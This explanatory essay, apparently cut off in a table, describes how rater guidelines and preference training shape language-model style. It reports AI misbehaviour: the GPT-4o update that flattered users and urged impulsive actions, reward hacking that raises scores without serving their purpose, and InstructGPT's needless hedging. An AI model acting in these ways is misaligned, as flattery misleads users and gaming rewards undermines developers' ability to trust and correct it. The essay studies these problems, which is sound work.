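# How rater rubrics and preference guidelines shape a language model's style, and whether controlling traits suppresses creativity

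## How instructions to raters end up in a model's style

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of existing writing. At that stage it has no fixed style and will continue a legal brief, a forum argument or a nursery rhyme, depending on the opening it is given. The style of a chat assistant, with its bulleted lists and even tone, comes from later training. People or other models judge candidate answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

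The people who do this judging are called raters, and companies pay them to compare, score or write answers. They follow rater guidelines, which are written instructions on what to reward and what to mark down. Some of these instructions cover content, such as getting facts right, and others, called style rules, cover manner, such as "few emojis" or "do not preach". Developers use style rules, among other means, for trait suppression, which means deliberately making one habit rarer. One objection to trait suppression is that it makes the model less creative. Whether it does depends first on how raters' choices become tendencies in the model.

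### From guidelines to a tuned model

Training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the steps that later work adopted. They started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors as raters, and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Raters write the answers they would like to see, and developers train the base model to imitate them. InstructGPT's training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts. If the guidelines ask for short paragraphs, the example answers have short paragraphs, and the model learns to produce them. Raters no longer write all the examples. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes on "ideal responses" from humans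 or existing models. A new model can pick up habits from an older model's text, including habits that no guideline mentions.

In the second step, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Training adjusts this network until its scores predict which of two answers a rater would pick. Raters who have read a style rule such as "do not preach" rank preachy answers lower, so the reward model gives similar answers lower scores.

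The third step needs no human labels. The model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called preference training, and a model that has been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training is called a tuned model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), found a shortcut that adjusts the model directly from the winning and losing answers, without a separate reward model. DPO has the same mathematical goal, so what follows about that goal applies to both methods.

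The steps also influence one another. Ouyang and colleagues trained several versions of the fine-tuned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, so the raters' comparisons affected even the step that was meant to rely on written examples.

Developers usually hire a data vendor to collect raters' judgements, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training from human feedback. The two agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, and the vendor's workers deliver judgements in weekly batches. Developers use the early batches partly to calibrate the instructions, and discard much of that data. Some companies base their guidelines on a published statement of intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented such a statement, which OpenAI said researchers and AI trainers working on human feedback would use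 as guidelines. Several of its entries are effectively style rules, including "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and a request to be thorough but efficient.

The choice of what to reward can also affect style. OpenAI rates answers on several signals, including correctness, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like them, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Other developers have a model score answers against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. In both cases, someone other than the raters decides how much style counts relative to substance.

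### Turning choices into a score

Raters give verdicts and the reinforcement-learning step needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp is the exponential function. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.62 gives 65%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. The probability approaches 100% as the gap widens. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters choose A 65 times in 100, the odds are 65 to 35, or 1.86, and the logarithm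 of 1.86 is 0.62. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Two properties of the formula matter for style. First, a reward has meaning only in comparison with another, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Second, the formula treats the split between raters as a measure of how strongly they prefer one answer. If A wins 65% of comparisons, the reward gap is 0.62 whether every rater slightly prefers A, two thirds strongly prefer it while the rest strongly dislike it, or many of the choices were careless.

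### The penalty, and the model that training aims at

If developers simply maximised the reward, the model would drift towards whatever strange text happened to score highest. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises the following quantity:

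average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. p is the set of probabilities that the model in training assigns to possible answers, and p₀ is the same for the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is the average of log(p/p₀) over the answers that the model in training gives, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started and a small one lets the reward dominate.

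This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point of their method:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The probability of answer y after training is its probability in the reference model, p₀, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the resulting distribution q, solving for the reward gives r = β log(q/p₀) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the quantity that training maximises, the p₀ terms cancel, leaving β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q). The first term does not depend on p, the model in training. The second is a penalty for differing from q, and it is zero only when p equals q, so q is the optimum. Preference training therefore pushes the model towards everything in q, including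 any habits it contains.

Z cancels when two answers are compared. The odds of A against B in the target equal the odds in the reference model times exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). Under Bradley-Terry, exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals the raters' own odds, so the target multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state an equivalent result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts the exponent between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. With β at 0.1, the optimal model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

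### A worked example: bulleted lists

Suppose a model uses a bulleted list in 20% of its answers before preference training. Raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use a list, and they choose the one with the list 65% of the time. The reward gap is therefore about 0.62. With β at 0.2, the odds of a list rise by a factor of exp(0.62 / 0.2), or about 22. This takes the odds from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 5.5, so the model now uses a list in about 85% of its answers.

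| β | The odds of a list multiply by | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 490 | 99% |

Nobody in this example wanted lists in 85% of answers, and raters chose the answer without a list in a third of comparisons. They expressed a mild preference, one comparison at a time, and the exponent turned it into a fixed habit. A β of 0.2 is also mild compared with the values Slocum and colleagues report. At 0.01, even a 55% preference would multiply the odds by about 500 million.

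The habit would affect more than layout. Manning's *Beyond ‘Just Style’*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, disputes the old dismissal of this kind of training as mere style transfer, arguing that style is intertwined with the information itself. Lists illustrate this, since an argument cut into bullets tends to lose the words that explain how one point leads to the next.

The example leaves out details that matter. Real answers with and without lists differ in other respects too, and a good reward model can learn that raters like lists for recipes and dislike them in letters of condolence. Lists would then spread only where raters like them. Training also stops before it reaches the target. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) discusses early stopping as a remedy and concludes that it cannot remove the distortion entirely,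 because the target itself is lopsided. The paper adds that the exaggeration would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly, so better raters or a more accurate reward model would not remove it.

### Does the penalty preserve variety?

The extreme case of this exaggeration is mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer each time, even where many answers would be equally good. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as a safeguard against it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a weak penalty the target distribution concentrates on a single solution, and a model that collapses has optimized the objective correctly.

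Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The second account fits the algebra better in one respect, because Xiao and colleagues show that a model trained with no penalty would always give the answer that 51% of people prefer, so removing the penalty makes the loss worse. Slocum and colleagues do establish that a single penalty setting, β, controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the reference model. A developer who raises β to protect variety therefore also limits the improvements that the training was for.

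The model may also be unable to reach the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer valid or invalid, where the ideal outcome would keep all the valid answers in their original proportions. The paper argues that if the network cannot represent that ideal, a small β instead makes it concentrate on fewer and fewer of the valid answers. This is a qualitative prediction from theory, and how much variety real models lose has to be measured.

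### Three kinds of judge

Human raters, reward models and LLM judges can all rank one answer above another, but they do so in different ways.

A human rater reads the answer and applies the guidelines, using personal judgement where they leave gaps. The rater usually didn't ask the question, so has to guess what the person who did wanted. Raters often disagree with each other. Those who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. Individual raters are not always consistent either. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers under deliberately generic instructions, once by picking the better answer and once by grading each answer separately. The preference implied by a student's grades matched that student's direct choice in only 60% of cases.

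A reward model is trained on raters' choices, not on the guidelines themselves, and it generalises from those choices to answers that no rater has seen. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on some raters' choices and checking whether they could predict the choices of others. The models predicted correctly about 72% of the time for the raters they had learned from and 70% for the others, roughly the rate at which raters agreed with one another. A reward model takes little enough compute to score every answer in a training run, but its scores look reliable even for text quite unlike its training examples.

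An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human, usually with written criteria in its prompt. A developer can therefore change a style rule by editing a sentence, without collecting new choices. But the judge's verdicts also reflect preferences it acquired in its own training. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave the same pairs to language models, found that the models tended to agree with one another more than the students did, and interpreted this as a possible sign of bias and lack of diversity. The models' labels correlated only moderately with the humans' preferences and agreed poorly on how much better the preferred answer was.

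### Why unwritten tastes count as much as written rules

The training data for a reward model include prompts, answers and raters' choices, but not the reasons for those choices. Suppose one rater picks an answer with a list because the guidelines recommend lists, and another, tired after a long shift, picks it because the list makes it look diligent. Both choices produce the same data point and raise the reward for lists by the same amount. A developer can delete the recommendation from the guidelines, but this does not remove the raters' own taste for lists, which the developer may not know about.

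According to Lambert, raters favour answers that agree with them, are long, use particular formatting, or open with words that make a good impression. Most of these preferences are not criteria that a developer would think to write down. Raters also favour text that sounds familiar.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that users' unwritten preferences can override a written rule. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a way of teaching models to apply the Model Spec's principles. The update added these votes as a reward signal, and the model became markedly more sycophantic. It praised users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. In its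 early assessment, the company said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user votes had probably amplified the shift. The update had done well in automated tests, and trial users had liked the model. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

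This is close to a textbook case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The votes were meant to measure helpfulness, but flattery was an easier way to win them. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives the intuition that reinforcement learning will always move whichever objective is easiest to move. Reward hacking differs from the list example, where the reward recorded the raters' taste accurately and the arithmetic exaggerated it. It also differs from formal compliance, in which an answer meets the stated criteria whether or not it serves their purpose. Formal compliance becomes reward hacking when training favors satisfying the letter of the criteria because that is easier than serving their purpose.

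### Quality, novelty and variety

"Creativity" can mean at least three things, and a change in training may raise one while lowering another. Quality is how well an answer fulfills the request. Novelty is how far an answer differs from what already exists or from what most writers would produce. Variety is how much a model's answers to the same request differ from one another. A reader can judge quality from a single story, but judging novelty requires a comparison with other people's stories, and judging variety requires several stories from the same model.

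Slocum and colleagues asked models for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. A model trained with DPO wrote twice about Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Both stories are grammatical and fit the request, so they have some quality but little variety. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, the doctor's name and relatives changed, but quality fell, and one story broke down halfway into scraps of computer code. A model could also produce novel stories without variety. If it told every doctor story from the point of view of the waiting-room clock, each one would be unlike what other writers produce, but the model would have no variety.

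Under the formula for the target, better answers become more likely to the extent that raters recognise their quality. Variety shrinks as β falls. Novelty raises an answer's odds only if raters reward it, because two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds however weak the penalty is, so an unusual answer stays just as rare relative to a common one that is equally good.

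The same property means that, in theory, a developer can remove one habit and leave the rest of the model's range alone. Suppose, in another invented case, that emojis appear in 20% of answers and that raters choose the version without them 65% of the time. With β at 0.2, the share of answers with emojis falls to about 1%, and the other answers stay in the same proportions to one another. This works only if the reward model penalizes emojis and nothing else. If the answers without emojis were also more sober, and the reward model learned from raters' choices to mark down playfulness in general, the same exponential formula would reduce playfulness too.

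## What raters have been told, from InstructGPT to Project Lily

A reward model can learn to penalize emojis without penalizing playfulness only if raters' choices distinguish between the two. Those choices depend partly on what developers tell raters to look for. In 2022, three laboratories described their instructions in some detail. OpenAI wrote long guidelines with an order of priority, Anthropic left most of the judgement to its raters, and DeepMind divided good behaviour into short rules that raters checked one at a time. All three focused mainly on usefulness, truth and harm. Guides that have leaked since then address style much more directly.

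### InstructGPT: long guidelines and an order of priority

Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors who trained InstructGPT to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. The few style rules came under helpfulness. Raters were to favour clear language and mark down answers that rambled or repeated the question. They also had to judge when a model could invent details. A polite reply to a user's email should not make up a prior engagement, but a letter to Socrates could supply its own context. The guidelines illustrated truthfulness with the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good answer would correct the false premise rather than call the matter unclear, which would be misleading.

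When these criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. A rater could rank the more helpful answer first only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, the guidelines suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

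That order applied only to the final evaluation. While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. The researchers had postponed the difficult design decisions needed to train a model to hold back when a user asks for something harmful. The excerpt that OpenAI published comes from the evaluation guidelines, so it doesn't show the priorities used to train the reward model.

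Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. These ratings were separate from the rankings that trained the reward model. The researchers had earlier asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they replaced that question with narrower ones because raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text.

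Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also hedged. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed unknowns such as the density of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues, who thought the pumpkin would probably explode, suspected that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about the limits of one's knowledge, so raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. The researchers did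 not test this by training a second model without the instruction, and they noted that how different instructions affect a model's behaviour needed more study. Still, this is an early case of developers tracing a verbal habit to something they had asked raters to reward.

### Anthropic's assistant: the raters' own sense of the words

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. They also hoped many varied judgements would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked set.

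Anthropic recruited its raters through the online labour marketplaces MTurk and Upwork. A rater chatted with the model about anything that text could help with, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that reply. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers came to think this task had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because it steered conversations towards harm. They recommended that other developers have raters mostly choose the better reply.

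Anthropic explicitly told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. The researchers believe this made the model somewhat more honest, but raters still often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

Raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar work. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, but the difference can't show what OpenAI's longer guidelines contributed, because OpenAI measured agreement among raters rather than between raters and researchers, and had also screened its raters.

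The interface also had a slider for raters to show how strongly they preferred one reply. Anthropic discarded preferences at the lowest setting and gave the rest equal weight. Among those it kept, a preference for a reply that avoided a serious mistake therefore counted as much as a preference for one with a pleasanter tone.

Loose instructions still produced usable data. Reward models trained on it did much better than plain language models on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that this result may not hold for real tasks. These crowdworkers were also the same kind of people whose choices had trained the model, so the model had been fitted to tastes that the writers had to guess.

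Another experiment tested how far a model could exploit peculiarities of the data. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant using only one of the reward models. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. Some of the later improvement was therefore specific to that half of the data, which is an early stage of reward hacking.

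### Sparrow: one rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant that answered questions and could search the web for evidence. They wrote 23 rules for it, drawing on published research into harmful language, and consulted an in-house legal expert for the rules about legal, financial and medical advice. Each rule was short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. One prohibited threatening statements, and another prohibited Sparrow from claiming to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs.

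Raters first completed a tutorial and comprehension checks. In one task, a rater received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. In the other, a rater read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations. DeepMind used data from the first task to train a rule reward model, which predicts whether a rater would judge that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. It used data from the second to train reward models for general preference. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of model to reward Sparrow for responses raters were likely to prefer and penalize it for likely rule violations.

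Recording which rule a response broke, such as the rule on claiming feelings, recovers some of the reasons that ordinary comparisons leave out. In principle, a developer could also drop that rule from training without collecting the rest of the data again, whereas a dislike mixed into thousands of overall preferences is much harder to remove.

When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, and raters preferred it to versions that had only been given a prompt. Raters still disagreed at times about whether a rule had been broken. Glaese and colleagues also found that training could amplify biases that show up only across many answers, even as Sparrow got better at following its rules. The rules and the raters' judgements covered one conversation at a time, so they could not capture these biases or a lack of variety across answers.

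### Leaked guides: Mint and Project Lily

Business Insider reported on guidelines for Mint, a Google project run on the contractor platform Outlier. The guidelines defined what made an answer "preachy" and required raters to give any such answer the lowest score. InstructGPT's raters had also noted whether an answer expressed a moral judgement, but they recorded this separately from their rankings.

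*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, gives a much fuller account of how OpenAI uses raters. It draws on leaked guides, messages between workers and prompts from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations and judge possible replies. Raters first read the prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has previously asked ChatGPT about. They then write down what the user seems to want, and finally rate and critique several replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the rating scale runs from 1 to 7.

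One of the guides defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, raters check whether a reply answers the question and whether it overuses emojis, flattery, a patronizing tone or "AI-speak". They also mark down replies that claim human experience. ChatGPT may say that it found information, but it should not begin a sentence with "as a chef" or tell someone "I know what that's like".

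DeepMind's rules for Sparrow also covered claims to have feelings. DeepMind classed these as a harm, alongside stereotypes and harassment, and had raters test for them separately. In Project Lily, such claims are among several faults of manner that can lower the same overall score, so a reply that scores 3 might be flattering, evasive or full of emojis. The written critique could identify the fault for training, but the reports do not establish that OpenAI trains on the critiques as well as the scores.

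Having raters write down the user's intent first is sensible, since they could otherwise approve an unhelpful reply just because it avoids listed faults such as emojis and flattery. Although the summary is still a guess at what the user wants, writing it also makes raters consider whether this particular user might want some playfulness in this reply.

Project Lily's raters flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise assess factual accuracy, and Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team does. This division has advantages, because people who are good at judging tone may know little about tax law. But raters who don't check facts can still reward a reply for sounding as if its facts had been checked. OpenAI then has to decide how to weigh a reply's good tone against an error that another team has found.

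### A complaint about changing rules

A Project Lily reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Ouyang and colleagues also revised their instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent. Their raters seem to have coped, since all 19 who answered a survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. But they were a small group who could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and a workforce of hundreds is harder to keep up to date.

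Rules about tone could conflict when, for example, a user writes that their father has died. A rater looking for warmth might reward a reply that expresses fellow feeling, while a rater checking for claims to human experience might mark it down for the same sentence. Both would be following the guide. A reward model trained on their scores, with different marks for similar replies, would probably favor an intermediate level of warmth that neither rater had chosen.

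Revising the guidelines causes a similar problem. If OpenAI tells raters in March to reward a friendly opening and in June to mark it down, then trains on scores from both months, the model learns from a blend of the two policies. Developers can avoid this by discarding the older scores, as Lambert says they often do with early batches, but then they have to pay for the work twice.

### What the Project Lily leak leaves open

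The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the leaked material does not identify which model the ratings were for. The material also does not show exactly how OpenAI used the ratings. OpenAI could have used them to train a reward model, to supply examples for supervised fine-tuning, or to test a nearly finished model. Each use would affect style differently, and testing would affect it only if someone acted on the results.

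The project's effect on ChatGPT is also unknown. The guides show what OpenAI wanted from ChatGPT, but no published measurement compares its answers before and after the project. If emojis have become rarer, a change in ChatGPT's standing instructions could explain it equally well. Public records are little help. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, gives OpenAI zero for naming the main sources of the usage data (data from its own products) that it trains on.

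All the articles about Project Lily rely on Cox's reporting, so they count as one source. OpenAI responded to him by explaining how it filters personal information out of conversations before raters see them, and later pointed to a page stating that humans may review content to improve its models. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the review exists than there is about its consequences. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

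### How published documents handle style

OpenAI also publishes the behaviour it wants from its models, in the *Model Spec* (2025). Much of the document consists of defaults, and every instruction in it has a level of authority. Nobody can override the instructions at the top level, which mostly concern serious harm. At the bottom level are guidelines, which even an implied request is enough to override. For example, there is a guideline against swearing, but a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides it without mentioning swearing. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level, to avoid being paternalistic.

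The document also explains why a model needs a default style. Someone who asks for code might want a detailed explanation or only the code. OpenAI thinks working out the better choice from general principles each time would be impractical and make the model less predictable. It therefore sets a default that users and developers can change.

A default such as "Avoid swearing unless the context calls for it" can be hard to teach through ratings, because the model learns the exception only if raters see prompts where swearing is appropriate and reward it there. If nearly every prompt comes from someone who wants a sober answer, the ratings will favour never swearing. The model would then avoid swearing even when playing the pirate, although the written policy allows it. When ratings are used to suppress a trait, the choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the wording of the rule.

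Anthropic's published counterpart is a constitution, a set of written principles for its Claude models. The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic collected human choices about helpfulness only and had a language model judge harmlessness by applying written principles. Raters therefore did not need to see the principles. In Bai and colleagues' method, by contrast, human raters judged both helpfulness and harmlessness using their own intuitions.

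Published style statements like these two documents are good evidence of what a company intends but weaker evidence of what raters have rewarded, because they are not the raters' instruction sheets. OpenAI has said that its trainers would use the Model Spec as guidelines, but a contractor on a particular project may not have read it, and Project Lily's raters had their own guides. OpenAI also cautions that the public version may omit some details and that its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

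### Choosing raters also sets a standard

Developers influence style before raters read the guidelines, because they choose the raters. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates partly on how closely their rankings matched those of OpenAI's researchers, and also scored the candidates' sample answers to sensitive prompts. They looked for about 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text, and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written samples, though they made the final selection subjectively. Choosing raters this way carries the researchers' tastes into the data, even on questions the guidelines leave open.

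The screening seems to have made little difference. OpenAI hired a second group of raters who did not take the test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, and they agreed with one another slightly more, at 77% against 73%. However, both groups came from the same suppliers and worked from OpenAI's instructions, and neither was a sample of the public. Of the 19 raters who answered a demographic survey, roughly three quarters were under 35, and Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities.

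Bai and colleagues selected raters for something closer to literary ability. They guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its replies, and checking someone's writing was easier than checking thousands of their choices. They first identified the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data at that point, and kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. Anthropic had counted on the wisdom of the crowd, but these 20 or so people made most of the early choices. If several of them liked a particular tone, few others could balance it.

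xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, stated its standard more openly in a 2026 job advertisement. The Indian newspaper Mint (unconnected with Google's project) reported that xAI wanted writing specialists to evaluate, refine and create text in their own genres. Novelists needed a deal with a major publishing house or sales of more than 50,000 copies, and screenwriters could qualify with credits on a platform such as Netflix or HBO. Journalists needed at least five years' experience and bylines in major outlets. For poetry, xAI wanted people who had mastered classical forms such as the haiku, sonnet and villanelle. It asked poets not to apply if their publication record was "primarily free verse", which has no fixed metre or rhyme scheme.

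There is a reasonable case for seeking poets who have published in fixed forms. A villanelle has 19 lines and repeats two of them in a set pattern, so a poet who has published several has demonstrated technical control, and a model's mistakes in the form are easy to point out. An assessor has much less to check in free verse. But the same specialists also have to judge creativity, imagination and how well a piece immerses the reader. A panel of formalists could reward regular metre in poems where nobody had asked for it, and Grok could learn the preference. The advertisement shows the taste xAI was hiring for, but not whom it hired or whether Grok's poems changed as a result.

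### Raters who hurry, guess or use AI

All these designs assume that raters read the answers and apply the instructions, but their working conditions do not always allow it. *The Guardian* interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates and moderates the output of Google's AI products. In the part of its report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), one worker described pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each, which the worker said had led to anxiety and panic attacks. Raters can rarely check an answer's claims in ten minutes, though they may have time to tell whether it uses headings.

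IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a later 404 Media report in which a contractor who has trained models for several firms says they either ignored the answers and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

The formula for the training target lets us estimate that difference. Suppose attentive raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, inattentive raters make a fifth of all choices, and β is 0.2. Training then raises the recorded odds to the fifth power.

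| What the inattentive fifth does | Recorded wins for the better answer | Its odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone is attentive) | 80% | 1,024 |
| Chooses at random | 74% | 187 |
| Picks the answer that attentive raters would reject | 68% | 43 |

The contractor is partly right. One saboteur among hundreds would barely change these numbers. Even if a fifth of the workforce chose at random, the model's preferences, strong or weak, would weaken but not reverse. Random choices do more damage when raters only slightly prefer a subtle quality, because a developer then needs many more comparisons to tell the preference from chance.

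Raters who use a chatbot to do their work cause a different problem, because a chatbot's choices are not random. IBTimes Australia describes internal rules against using AI on OpenAI-related projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of three contractors interviewed about those projects said that people had been removed for using AI. One former contractor shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies some of the raters, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

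Staff who audit the raters may not use Grammarly or AI translation. They also may not use AI detectors, which their guidelines call unreliable, and instead look for a pattern of clues, such as repetitive phrasing, heavy use of em dashes and unusually quick work. The first two are matters of style, so a rater who just likes dashes could be suspected of using AI. A rater who lets a chatbot choose between answers but writes the comments personally would show only the last of these clues, unusually quick work.

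How much this matters depends on whether the chatbot's preferences differ from the raters'. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of human choices favour a plain answer over a heavily formatted one. Raters secretly let a chatbot make 30% of all the choices, and it picks the formatted answer 80% of the time. The plain answer then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, of recorded comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour formatting slightly even though most human choices went the other way. If raters used different chatbots, the biases would not necessarily cancel out, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than people did.

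## Long, formatted and confident answers that outscored better ones

A rater who reads every answer and follows the guidelines can still pick the worse one. Since 2023, several groups have measured how much surface features such as length, headings and a confident tone raise an answer's score. They first studied human raters and early reward models, and more recently reward models near the top of the rankings.

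### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked what preference training had improved. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT had 19,600 human judgements of answers to open questions. The Stack Exchange set had 100,000 pairs of technical answers, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD had 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, with one reply in each pair written by a model to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

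Training made answers longer in all three cases. To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Rewards would rise within the bins if the model had learned to write better answers of a given length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from within the bins, and the rest came from moving to longer answers.

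Next, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. The last two columns of the table show how often each trained model beat the same model before preference training.

| Data | Tokens before and after standard training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
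| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

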